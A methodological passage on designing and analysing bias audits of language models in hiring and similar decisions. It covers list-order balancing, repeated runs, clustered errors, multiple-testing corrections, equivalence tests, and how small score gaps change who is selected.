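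In one test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B more sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping them changed 40 to 67 per cent of the model's choices with reasoning on, and 18 to 27 per cent with it off. Reasoning had the opposite effect on exam questions, perhaps because they have a right answer for the model to find, whereas many of the questions in this test did not contain enough information for one. A choice between two equally good candidates also has no right answer.

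### Balancing the order of four candidates

Auditors usually vary the list order so that no group benefits overall from its position. Random shuffling achieves this only over many prompts. In 100 prompts, a candidate expected to come first 25 times could easily come first 18 or 32 times.

With two candidates, running both orders puts each candidate in each place once. With four, a list and its reverse put every candidate ahead of every other once, but don't put every candidate in every place. If the list is Claire, Keisha, Marisol, Grace, then Claire is always first or last and Keisha is always in the middle, so a model that favours middle positions, like GPT-4o-mini, would give Keisha an advantage over Claire.

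Rotation moves the first name to the end of the list for each new prompt. The table compares rotation with a Williams square, an arrangement statisticians have used since 1949.

| Prompt | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claire, Keisha, Marisol, Grace | Claire, Keisha, Grace, Marisol |
| 2 | Keisha, Marisol, Grace, Claire | Keisha, Marisol, Claire, Grace |
| 3 | Marisol, Grace, Claire, Keisha | Marisol, Grace, Keisha, Claire |
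| 4 | Grace, Claire, Keisha, Marisol | Grace, Claire, Marisol, Keisha |

Rotation and the Williams square are both Latin squares, in which each name takes each place once. But rotation puts Claire ahead of Keisha in three of the four prompts, and directly before her each time. If Keisha's résumé looks weaker whenever Claire's comes earlier, rotation will exaggerate Keisha's disadvantage. In the Williams square, Claire and Keisha are each ahead of the other in two prompts, and every name comes directly before every other name once.

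Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, trace the weakness of rotation to what they call precedence cycles, in which A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Rotating the list A, B, C produces B, C, A and C, A, B. All three lists have the same circular order, so the effect never cancels out. Reversing the list to C, B, A also reverses the effect, and a Williams square contains the reverse of each of its lists.

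In a November 2026 test, five models chose the best of four chatbot responses, 500 times each, in all 24 possible orders. Averaging over four random orders would leave, on average, 21.7 per cent of the variation due to order. Rotation left 6.0 to 10.8 per cent, depending on the model, and Williams squares, which need no more prompts than rotation, left 3.3 to 7.7 per cent.

Balancing neighbours matters because a model's decision on one application can affect the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals, one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about 3.4 points of that gap could arise because accepting a good proposal leaves slightly weaker ones for later. But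 the effect remained in all three models after the researchers accounted for each proposal's quality.

Li and Ding also show that average acceptance rates can misstate the difference in quality between two groups, no matter how many orders the auditor runs. The previous decision influences borderline proposals more than clear ones, so the result depends on how many borderline proposals each group has. A bias audit can largely avoid this problem by giving every group the same résumés. If names make no difference, the groups' average rates will then agree, apart from chance.

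When the four résumés differ, the auditor also has to balance which name goes on which résumé and where each résumé appears in the list. A Graeco-Latin square does both in four prompts, but no Graeco-Latin square of that size also puts every name directly before every other name. An auditor who wants all three can run the Williams square four times, moving each name to a new résumé each time, which takes 16 prompts.

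### Stable averages and unstable decisions

Balancing removes the position effect from a group's average, but the individual decisions still depend on the order. In the test with chatbot responses, changing the order changed the winner in 164 to 469 of the 500 cases, depending on the model. When Yuan and Yuan averaged over Williams squares built from different starting orders, the winners still differed 8.7 per cent of the time for Qwen3.8-27B and 19.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Greater stability did not reliably make the choices more accurate.

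Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend reporting how often individual answers change alongside every average. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first candidate can pass a balanced audit, because every group receives the same share of top picks. An employer would probably run each list only once, in whatever order the software supplies. If that order were alphabetical by surname, this model would choose Grace Nguyen over Marisol Ortega, Keisha Robinson and Claire Sullivan every time.

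## Sample size, repeated runs and what a null result means

An auditor can make an estimate more precise by sending the same materials again or by adding new ones. Here, a set of materials is one résumé with one pair of names. In each run, the auditor sends the model the résumé once under each name and records the difference between the answers. More runs average out the model's randomness, but they can't correct for an unusual résumé or pair of names.

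### What repetition buys

If an auditor uses m sets and runs each one r times, the variance of the average gap is

Var(gap) = σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m × r)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the true gap from one set to another, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the result from one run to the next within a set. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. Suppose σ_b is 0.05 and σ_w is 0.5, which is roughly what yes-or-no answers would produce if a quarter of the pairs were discordant. The auditor can afford 1,000 runs.

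| Sets | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

With one set, almost all the error comes from the choice of set, and even a million runs would leave a standard error of 0.05. The auditor would not notice, because a single set contains no information about how sets differ. The usual calculation therefore gives 0.5 / √1,000 = 0.016, the same figure as in the last row.

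Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much error comes from using a single prompt template in a test of stereotypes. They collected answers from eight models to 200 statements in hundreds of templates, then simulated auditors limited to 200 answers per model. Auditors who used one template missed the score from the full collection by 10.63 percentage points on average, while those who picked 200 combinations of template and statement at random missed it by 1.86 points. The templates differed in task and role as well as wording, so an auditor studying one fixed hiring prompt would probably gain less from varying the template.

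Repeats can still be worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, averaging repeated answers reduced the difference needed for significance from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A name swap also compares answers to nearly identical prompts, so randomness may dominate there too. However, adding new résumés reduces both sources of error, so repeats make most sense when suitable résumés are scarce.

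Repeated runs bring diminishing returns. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

High agreement between repeated runs does not show that a score would be similar with other prompts or models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. Agreement between five runs of the same prompt and model was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once Kishore allowed for other reasonable prompts and models. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so the exact figures don't describe real models.

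### Repeats at temperature zero

If a model always returns the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information. An auditor who counts a thousand repeats as a thousand observations will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) likewise warns psychologists against treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people.

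Setting the temperature to zero removes only some of the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 13.3 per cent of its judgements between repeats at a temperature of one and 2.8 per cent at zero. GPT-4.1-mini showed a smaller reduction, from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation has little effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline applicants are therefore the most likely to get different decisions from identical requests.

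Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this also changes the model's behaviour. Small preferences can disappear, as they did in the forced choices Yin and colleagues studied. But an employer who runs the model at temperature zero should audit it at zero, because that setting produces the decisions applicants will receive.

Auditors can't control the temperature of some recent models, so they need repeated runs to find out how much the answers vary. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected any temperature setting, and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted one but ignored it.

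### Answers that are not independent

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. Facchini asked models how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university. She tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same prompts and the same version label for GPT-4.1. Founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names in the first test, but the difference was zero in the second.

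Each test produced 900 answers about French founders, but those founders had only six different names. When Facchini treated every answer as independent, the change had a p-value below 0.001 after correction for nine comparisons. With the name as the unit of analysis, the corrected p-value was 0.13. A joint test of all nine comparisons still showed a change in the overall pattern, but the evidence could not establish which groups were responsible.

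The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows answers that share a name, a résumé or a job advertisement to vary together. If clusters contain k observations each and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages influence a model's judgements, had 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but the design effect is about 9.7, so the observations carry as much information as roughly 870 independent ones.

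Clustering matters much less when clusters are small, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, which had four pairs per job advertisement. They calculated the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo by resampling whole advertisements 2,000 times. Treating all the pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, which is a concern for audits with five names per group or a dozen base résumés. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the standard formulas fail in small samples, with or without clustering.

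In a ranking probe, the ranks within a bundle also depend on each other. Four ranks without ties always add up to 10, so when one candidate moves up a place, the other three together move down one. A report that White candidates rank higher than average and Asian candidates lower may therefore describe a single effect. If a model ranks four candidates at random, any two ranks have a correlation of −1/3, and treating them as independent makes the standard error of the difference between two groups about 13 per cent too small. The auditor should treat each bundle as one observation.

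Ties complicate this when the prompt demands a strict order, because a tied reply is then invalid. Discarding tied replies removes the cases in which the groups did equally well. Lukk excluded them from the main analysis, then added them back as differences of zero as a check. In transparent bundles, this reduced the average differences by 7 per cent for race and 14 per cent for gender. The main estimate for Asian claimants changed only from 0.067 to 0.065 places behind White claimants.

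### Many tests at once

Auditors often compare several groups in several models and tasks, which means running many tests. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, 36 tests of a model with no bias would produce 1.8 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84 per cent.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. The p-values for Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash, 0.019 and 0.041, are well above that. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, rather than the chance of getting any false positives at all. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with the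 Bonferroni threshold, the second with twice that threshold, and so on, and treats every result up to the last one that passes as significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran applied this method to 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after correction. In one comparison, which would have been significant if tested alone, loan applicants with Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than those with White names (95 per cent interval 0.016 to 0.074, p between 0.002 and 0.003). Correction protects against false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, a difference has to be about 44 per cent larger for the audit to have the same chance of detecting it.

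### The smallest difference an audit can find

An estimate is significant at the usual threshold when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all audits would miss it, because half of the estimates would fall below the threshold. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

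MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

In the invented audit of accounts assistants, 60 of 1,000 pairs favoured the White name and 40 favoured the Black one. McNemar's statistic is 19² / 100 = 3.61, just short of the 3.84 required, so the auditor would have to report no significant bias. But the estimated gap is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about 0 to 4 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points, and an audit of this size would miss a true gap of 2 points about half the time.

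GPT-3.5-turbo provides a real example. It favoured White names by 2.12 points, and 5.8 per cent of its pairs were discordant. Smaller audits of the same model would have had the following chances of detecting that gap:

| Pairs | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.52 | 4.3 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 1.1 | over 99% |
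| 24,024 | 0.16 | 0.4 | over 99% |

About seven in ten audits with 250 pairs would have found no significant difference even though the model was biased. Published audits are often closer to the top of this table than the bottom. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs in its final tests and found biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points. With the same share of discordant pairs, a test with 766 pairs could reliably detect a gap of about 2.4 points, and a test with 2,500 pairs could reliably detect a gap of about 1.3 points. Both would usually miss the smaller gaps that Gao and colleagues found in most later models.

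### Showing that a difference is small

To show that a model's bias is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The model passes only if the data contradict this assumption, which requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie between minus and plus the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this test for compliance audits because it puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a company can pass an ordinary significance test by collecting too little data.

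The accounts audit found no significant bias, but it also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, because its 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the audit was too small. A large audit can find a bias that is statistically significant but small enough to pass an equivalence test. Gemma-4-31B favoured Black names by 0.67 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.47 to 0.87, and would pass with a margin of 1 point.

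Facchini used equivalence tests to check which of GPT-4.1's biases had stayed the same over the year. None of the nine changes in bias was individually significant when the name was the unit of analysis. The tests ruled out a change as large as 0.20 standard deviations for five of the nine, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 for any of them. The lack of a significant change was therefore weak evidence that a 2025 audit still described the model in 2026.

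Vohra and Ravikiran's first ranking test in hiring had a minimum detectable effect of 0.251 places. They were looking for a penalty like the 0.067-place one Lukk had found for Asian claimants, so their failure to find one was very weak evidence that there was none. They then added 600 bundles to the original 150, and the difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 places. The 90 per cent interval ruled out differences larger than 0.052 places, which was within the margin of 0.067 they had set before the extension.

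They disclose that they decided on the extension after seeing the first result. They took the margin from Lukk's published result for Asian claimants but compared Black applicants with White ones, so the test does not rule out a penalty of that size for Asian applicants. Passing the test shows only that the effect is smaller than Lukk's, and a smaller effect could still be harmful. The rankings could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in triage.

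### Planted disparities

Another way to check a null result is to add a known difference to the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of four sizes in their triage rankings.

| Planted difference | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

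The analysis reliably detected the two larger differences. The estimates for the two smaller ones were close to the planted values, but both intervals included zero, so an auditor who didn't know about the planted differences would have reported no effect. The published ranking penalty is also in this range, which is too small for the analysis to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the planted differences are weaker support for their null result than the equivalence tests are.

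A planted disparity tests only the steps after the model answers. The analysis would have recovered the planted differences even if the models had not associated the names with any race.

The auditor also has to test for the right kind of difference. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated ratings, and neither the reliability calculations nor a comparison with simulated human raters revealed it. The ratings correlated with the simulated human ratings at 0.88, above the usual benchmark of 0.70. The preference appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human ratings grew with the length of the text.

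### A false gap from an uneven deal

A large sample can't correct a design in which the groups receive different materials. Vohra and Ravikiran found this in their own audit when they reworded the rating instruction to see whether the results changed. With the first rewording, hiring applications with White names averaged 3.43 out of 5 and those with Black names averaged 3.01. The gap was 0.42 points, or 0.32 standard deviations, and its interval was well above zero. A slight change in wording appeared to turn a small advantage for Black applicants into a large penalty.

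The cause was how they had assigned the names. They stepped through a list of 12 applications and a list of 40 names together, and because both numbers are divisible by four, each application was paired with only ten of the names. As a result, Black names went to weaker applications more often. Under the original wording, the applications that received Black names in this test had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those that received White names. In the main test, where every name appeared on every application, both averages were 3.18.

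When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to −0.01 standard deviations. When they repeated the test with an equal quota of names from each group on every application, the effect was +0.01. More requests under the faulty schedule would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate. An auditor can catch this error by comparing the average quality of the applications assigned to each group before looking at any results, especially in a follow-up test that uses only part of the original design.

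### What a fixed number of requests can detect

Ranking probes can use fewer prompts than ratings because each prompt contains several applications, but Lukk's data suggests that they may not reduce the total number of applications needed. Each model rated 600 requests for aid and ranked 180 bundles of four requests that varied by race. The standard errors for race were almost the same, about 0.023 rating points and 0.025 places, but the rankings contained 720 requests, slightly more than the ratings. Measuring gender bias took another 360 ranking prompts, while the ratings for it were the same 600.

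Vohra and Ravikiran's results favour ratings more clearly. In each field, every model gave 480 ratings and ranked 150 disguised bundles. The table shows the minimum detectable effects in standard deviations. The last column gives an estimated minimum for 480 rankings, assuming the error shrinks with the square root of the number of bundles.

| Field | 480 ratings | 150 rankings | 480 rankings (estimated) |
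|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Lending | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Triage | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The ratings were more sensitive probably because each application appeared under all 40 names, so differences in quality cancelled out. The disguised bundles mixed applications of four quality levels, and a slight preference for a name will rarely move a candidate past a clearly better one.

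Yes-or-no hiring decisions had the smallest minimum detectable effect, 0.47 percentage points or 0.01 standard deviations. The estimate could be this precise only if the name almost never changed a decision. There were 12 base résumés, and perhaps none was close enough to the cut-off for the name to matter, so the figure may not apply to a larger and more varied pool of applicants.

Rankings compare better with separate ratings when the résumés are identical. Suppose a model's score for an application varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and a name adds a small constant. The minimum detectable effect is 0.18 with 1,000 separate ratings, 500 for each name, and 0.16 with 1,000 choices between two applications, where the higher score wins. But each choice requires the model to read two applications, and with 2,000 ratings, which involve the same amount of reading, the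 minimum detectable effect is 0.13. Choices are therefore slightly more efficient per request, while ratings are more efficient per application read, which is closer to what the auditor pays for.

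## How small score differences change who is selected

Suppose a model rates applications on a five-point scale and gives Claire 0.05 points more than Keisha on average. An auditor who compares average ratings will report this gap, which sounds negligible. If the auditor instead has the model choose between two applications, they will report how often Claire wins, which depends on how else the applications differ.

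### From a score gap to a win rate

Let d be the average gap between the two names, and let s be the standard deviation of everything else in a score, including the quality of the résumé and the model's randomness. If each woman's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the difference between their scores follows a bell curve centred on d. Its standard deviation is √2 × s, because both scores vary. Claire wins when the difference is above zero, so

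P(Claire beats Keisha) = Φ(d / (√2 × s))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.05, the formula gives these win rates:

| Spread of everything else (s) | Claire's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 51.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% |
| 0.1 | 63.8% |
| 0.02 | 96.1% |

The hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran report imply a spread, s, of about 1.3 points, which is large because the applications differed a lot in quality. With identical résumés, only the model's randomness remains, so s can be far smaller and a small preference has more effect on who is selected. The 51 per cent figure applies to two applicants picked at random from a mixed pool, and the 64 per cent figure applies to two who are equally good. An employer may face both situations, since most applicants differ clearly in quality but the last two contenders for an interview may not.

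An auditor can't compare a win rate with a rating gap, d, without also knowing s. A win rate of 64 per cent means that d is half of s, which is 0.05 points if s is 0.1 but 0.65 points if s is 1.3. Lukk similarly warns that effect sizes in FairFund-Bench's ratings and rankings are not comparable.

The formula needs adjusting when a model gives only whole-number ratings, because matched résumés will then mostly tie. It also assumes that a model choosing between two applications relies on the scores it would have given them separately. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested rated identical applications as tied when the prompt allowed it, so they may not have relied on such scores.

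### Selection by cut-off

Many employers would interview everyone above a fixed score. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated how small score gaps would change who gets an interview under such a rule. (They are not the An, Acquaye and colleagues who tested acceptance and rejection emails.) They invented about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work experience, education and skills at random from real ones. They gave each the name of a Black or White man or woman and had GPT-3.5 score it out of 100. About 35 per cent of the résumés scored 80 or more. The table compares each group with White men who had similar résumés.

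| Group | Difference in average score | Difference in chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

Score differences of less than half a point changed a group's chance of passing by up to 1.7 percentage points, which is noticeable but not enormous. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.91.

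The differences in the two columns aren't proportional. White women's score advantage was about a quarter smaller than Black men's disadvantage, but the effects on passing were the same size. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. As with the clustered scores that Lippens found, a small average loss then probably means that a few applicants dropped a full five-point step, and the effect on selection depends on how many of them fell below the cut-off. An, Huang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 60 to 85, and their main figures apply only to a cut-off of 80.

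The researchers later extended the audit to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher than men. Black men scored below White men in "most" models according to one passage, but in all five according to another. In contrast to the advantage for women in this audit, Gao and colleagues found that women were at a disadvantage when they asked GPT-3.5-turbo for yes-or-no decisions.

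The VoxDev article estimates that the effects could reach about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. These are not counts of jobs gained or lost, because the researchers compared each group with White men rather than with the result an unbiased model would give. A cut-off also doesn't limit how many people pass, whereas if the number of jobs is fixed, one group's gains must equal the others' losses.

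A stricter cut-off makes the same preference look smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms. With the same 0.05-point preference and a spread of 1.3, if half of the applicants with names like Keisha's pass, 51.5 per cent of those with names like Claire's do. If the employer raises the cut-off until only 1 per cent of the first group pass, 1.11 per cent of the second group do. The gap shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.11, but the first group goes from passing 3 per cent less often than the second to passing nearly 10 per cent less often.

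### Selection by quota

An employer with a fixed number of places has no set cut-off score. Cyberey and colleagues tested whether the measures auditors usually calculate from scores predict who gets the places.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models on two tasks. In résumé screening, the models judged whether a candidate suited a job, and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the score. They then simulated 1,800 selection rounds, each time selecting the highest scorers from a pool of eight candidates, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. In essay grading, the models rated essays by native English speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories, and the researchers selected from pools of ten.

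The researchers compared the average score gap with the rank-biserial correlation, which depends only on who outscores whom. To calculate it, an auditor pairs every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B:

rank-biserial correlation = f − u

where f is the share of pairs in which A's candidate scores higher and u is the share in which B's does. It runs from −1, when B's candidate always wins, to +1, when A's always does. Without ties it is simply twice the win rate minus one, so a win rate of 64 per cent gives 0.28.

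The next table shows how closely each measure correlated with the gap in selection rates across models, groups, and jobs or essay topics. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Résumé screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

In résumé screening, the average score gap was only weakly correlated with the selection gap. The correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 with anywhere from one to five places. An auditor who used the average score gap to choose the fairest model could easily have picked one of the more biased ones.

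Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because of how their scores are distributed. The essay ratings were fairly symmetrical, while most résumé scores were high and a few were extremely low. Suppose every candidate in one group scores 0.95, while in another group nine candidates score 0.96 and one scores 0.10. The second group has the lower average, 0.874, but its candidates win nine out of ten comparisons with the first group and would take the first nine places in a combined ranking.

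Some of the agreement behind the 0.86 is built in, because the researchers calculated the rank-biserial correlation and the simulated selections from the same scores, and both depend only on the order of those scores. The poor result for the average score gap is more informative. All ten models are now old, the largest being Llama 3 70B from 2024, and newer models may distribute their scores differently.

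### What the rank-biserial correlation leaves out

The average score gap and the rank-biserial correlation can both fail to show which group is selected. Suppose three candidates in group A score 90, 60 and 60, and three in group B score 70 each. Both groups average 70, so the average score gap is zero. Group A wins three of the nine cross-group pairs and loses six, so the rank-biserial correlation is 3/9 − 6/9 = −0.33, in favour of group B. But if there is only one place, it goes to the group A candidate who scored 90.

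| Places | Selected from group A | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |

The advantage shifts from one group to the other as the number of places grows, and no single number calculated from the scores can describe this shift. An auditor who reports a bias in selection therefore has to state how many places there were and how many candidates competed for them.

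The rank-biserial correlation also ignores how far apart the candidates' scores are. A November 2026 test in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers, who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, used language models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages. They then made 669 twins that differed only in gendered wording, such as pronouns and the masculine or feminine form of a job title. Eleven embedding models ranked the profiles against 200 project descriptions.

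The researchers used a matched-pairs version of the rank-biserial correlation, which compares each profile only with its own twin, leaves out pairs with tied ranks, and gives more weight to larger shifts. A negative value means that the masculine version usually ranked higher. They also measured the average shift in rank and the top-ten overlap, which is how often both twins reached the top ten when at least one did.

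| Model and language | Rank-biserial correlation | Average shift in places | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base), English | −0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| E5 (base), French | −0.99 | 525 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3, English | +0.98 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Arctic Embed (m), French | −0.03 | 162 | 0.62 |

E5 had the same nearly extreme correlation in English and French. In English, the wording moved a profile by less than half a place on average and never changed whether it reached the top ten. In French, only one of the twins reached the top ten in four cases out of five. Arctic Embed had almost no overall preference in French, but the wording often changed whether a freelancer appeared in the top ten.

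English twins differ by little more than the gender cue in a few pronouns. Comparing them magnifies this small difference, just as it turned a gap of 0.05 points into a win rate of 96 per cent. Jouanneau and colleagues recommend reading the correlation together with the shift in rank. The average shift can also mislead, because most large shifts happened far below the places a recruiter would look at. The overlap figures are closer to what matters for a freelancer, but some of them seem to rest on very few cases, since values such as 0.00, 0.33 and 0.50 appear elsewhere in the results.

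### Level and spread

Group A did well in the small example because its scores were more spread out. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call a difference in variance "spread bias" and a difference in average outcomes "level bias".

The spread of scores matters most when few candidates are selected. Suppose two groups both average 70 and their scores follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. With a cut-off of 90, 2.3 per cent of the first group pass and 4.8 per cent of the second. With a cut-off of 60, 84 per cent of the first group pass and 80 per cent of the second. An auditor who compared only the averages would find no bias at either cut-off.

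To test for both kinds of bias, Wang, Wu and colleagues used a method they call ranking after scoring. They took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction and made three versions of each, one marked "Gender: Male", one marked "Gender: Female" and one unmarked. Ten models scored each version separately on a scale from 0 to 10. They then ranked the three versions of each résumé by score, giving tied versions the average of the ranks they shared. If the female and unmarked versions both score 8 and the male version scores 7, the first two each rank 1.5 and the male version ranks 3, so the rank gap between the female and male versions is 1.5.

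The unmarked version helps show whether a gap comes from a bonus for one gender or a penalty for the other. But ranks don't show the size of the difference. The male version would have the same rank whether it scored 7.9 or 2, and because the three résumés are otherwise identical, even a trivial but consistent preference can produce a large rank gap. The researchers also tested the raw scores, with very similar results.

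All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average. The gap was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of them, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. No model showed a significant difference in spread. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompt stated the gender outright, so the results may not apply to newer models or to prompts where only a name implies the gender.

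Wang, Wu and colleagues also calculated an impact ratio from the ranks, and found that the four-fifths rule flagged only some of the cases their significance tests flagged. They conclude that the rule misses bias. This is partly because they counted a tie as a selection for both genders. If the two versions tie on 60 per cent of résumés, the woman ranks higher on 25 per cent and the man on 15 per cent, the ratio is 75/85 = 0.88, which passes. Without the ties it would be 15/25 = 0.60. An employer with one place can't select both, so the second figure may be more relevant if few ties are broken by something other than gender.

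They then shortened the résumés to about 10, 40 and 60 per cent of their content to see whether the bias depended on how much information the model had about the applicant. They detected a change in the gap for only two models, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet, and concluded that the other eight had a fixed preference. That conclusion is too strong, because their significance threshold of 0.0005, lowered to correct for 100 tests, makes real changes easy to miss.

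### Shortlists of top scorers

The strictest shortlist admits only candidates with the highest score. Tan and colleagues simulated this with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of their 100 Singapore résumés had 41 versions, one without cues and 40 with cues to ethnicity and gender, and every model scored every version from 1 to 100. If the cues made no difference, all 41 versions would tie for first place and every group would be shortlisted for every job.

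On average, a group reached the top score in only about 30 per cent of jobs. Small changes in score were enough to cause this, because a version that falls even one point short misses the shortlist. The gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. Most of the instability therefore did not come from differences between groups, and some of it may be a reaction to different hobbies.

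The original prompt told the models to use the full range of scores, which could have created some of these differences. Tan and colleagues repeated the test on four smaller models and instructed them to give identical candidates identical scores. GPT-5-mini's average rate of reaching the top score rose only from 6.5 to 7.0 per cent, and the average gap between the best and worst groups across the four models fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

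## What happens when the same models are both rated and ranked

If a model ranked applicants by the scores it would have given them separately, its ratings and rankings would usually favour the same group. There are exceptions, for example when one group's scores are more spread out. But a clear reversal would suggest that the model judges people differently when their applications appear together. Several studies have had the same models both rate and rank, but only two kept the question the same.

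### Fourteen models and 600 requests for aid

Lukk published FairFund-Bench in July 2026 to test whether an audit's format could explain why earlier audits had disagreed. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, covering 15 situations in which someone needs money for medical care, rent or education. Each situation has five versions that differ in the reason given for the need. In one rent appeal, the writer has lost the use of a car because of an accident, engine trouble the writer had ignored, or a drink-driving crash. A fourth version adds that the writer has started counselling, and a fifth gives no reason. Combining the 75 appeals with four racial groups and two genders produces 600 requests. Lukk checked their length and content against about 1.3 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe.

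The models rated the funding priority of each request from 1 to 5, one request per prompt. They also ranked bundles of requests by funding priority, so only the format of the question changed. The 14 models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares each group with White claimants and gives 95 per cent intervals. A positive number means the group was treated better than White claimants.

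| Group | Ratings (points) | Rankings (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No difference detected |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

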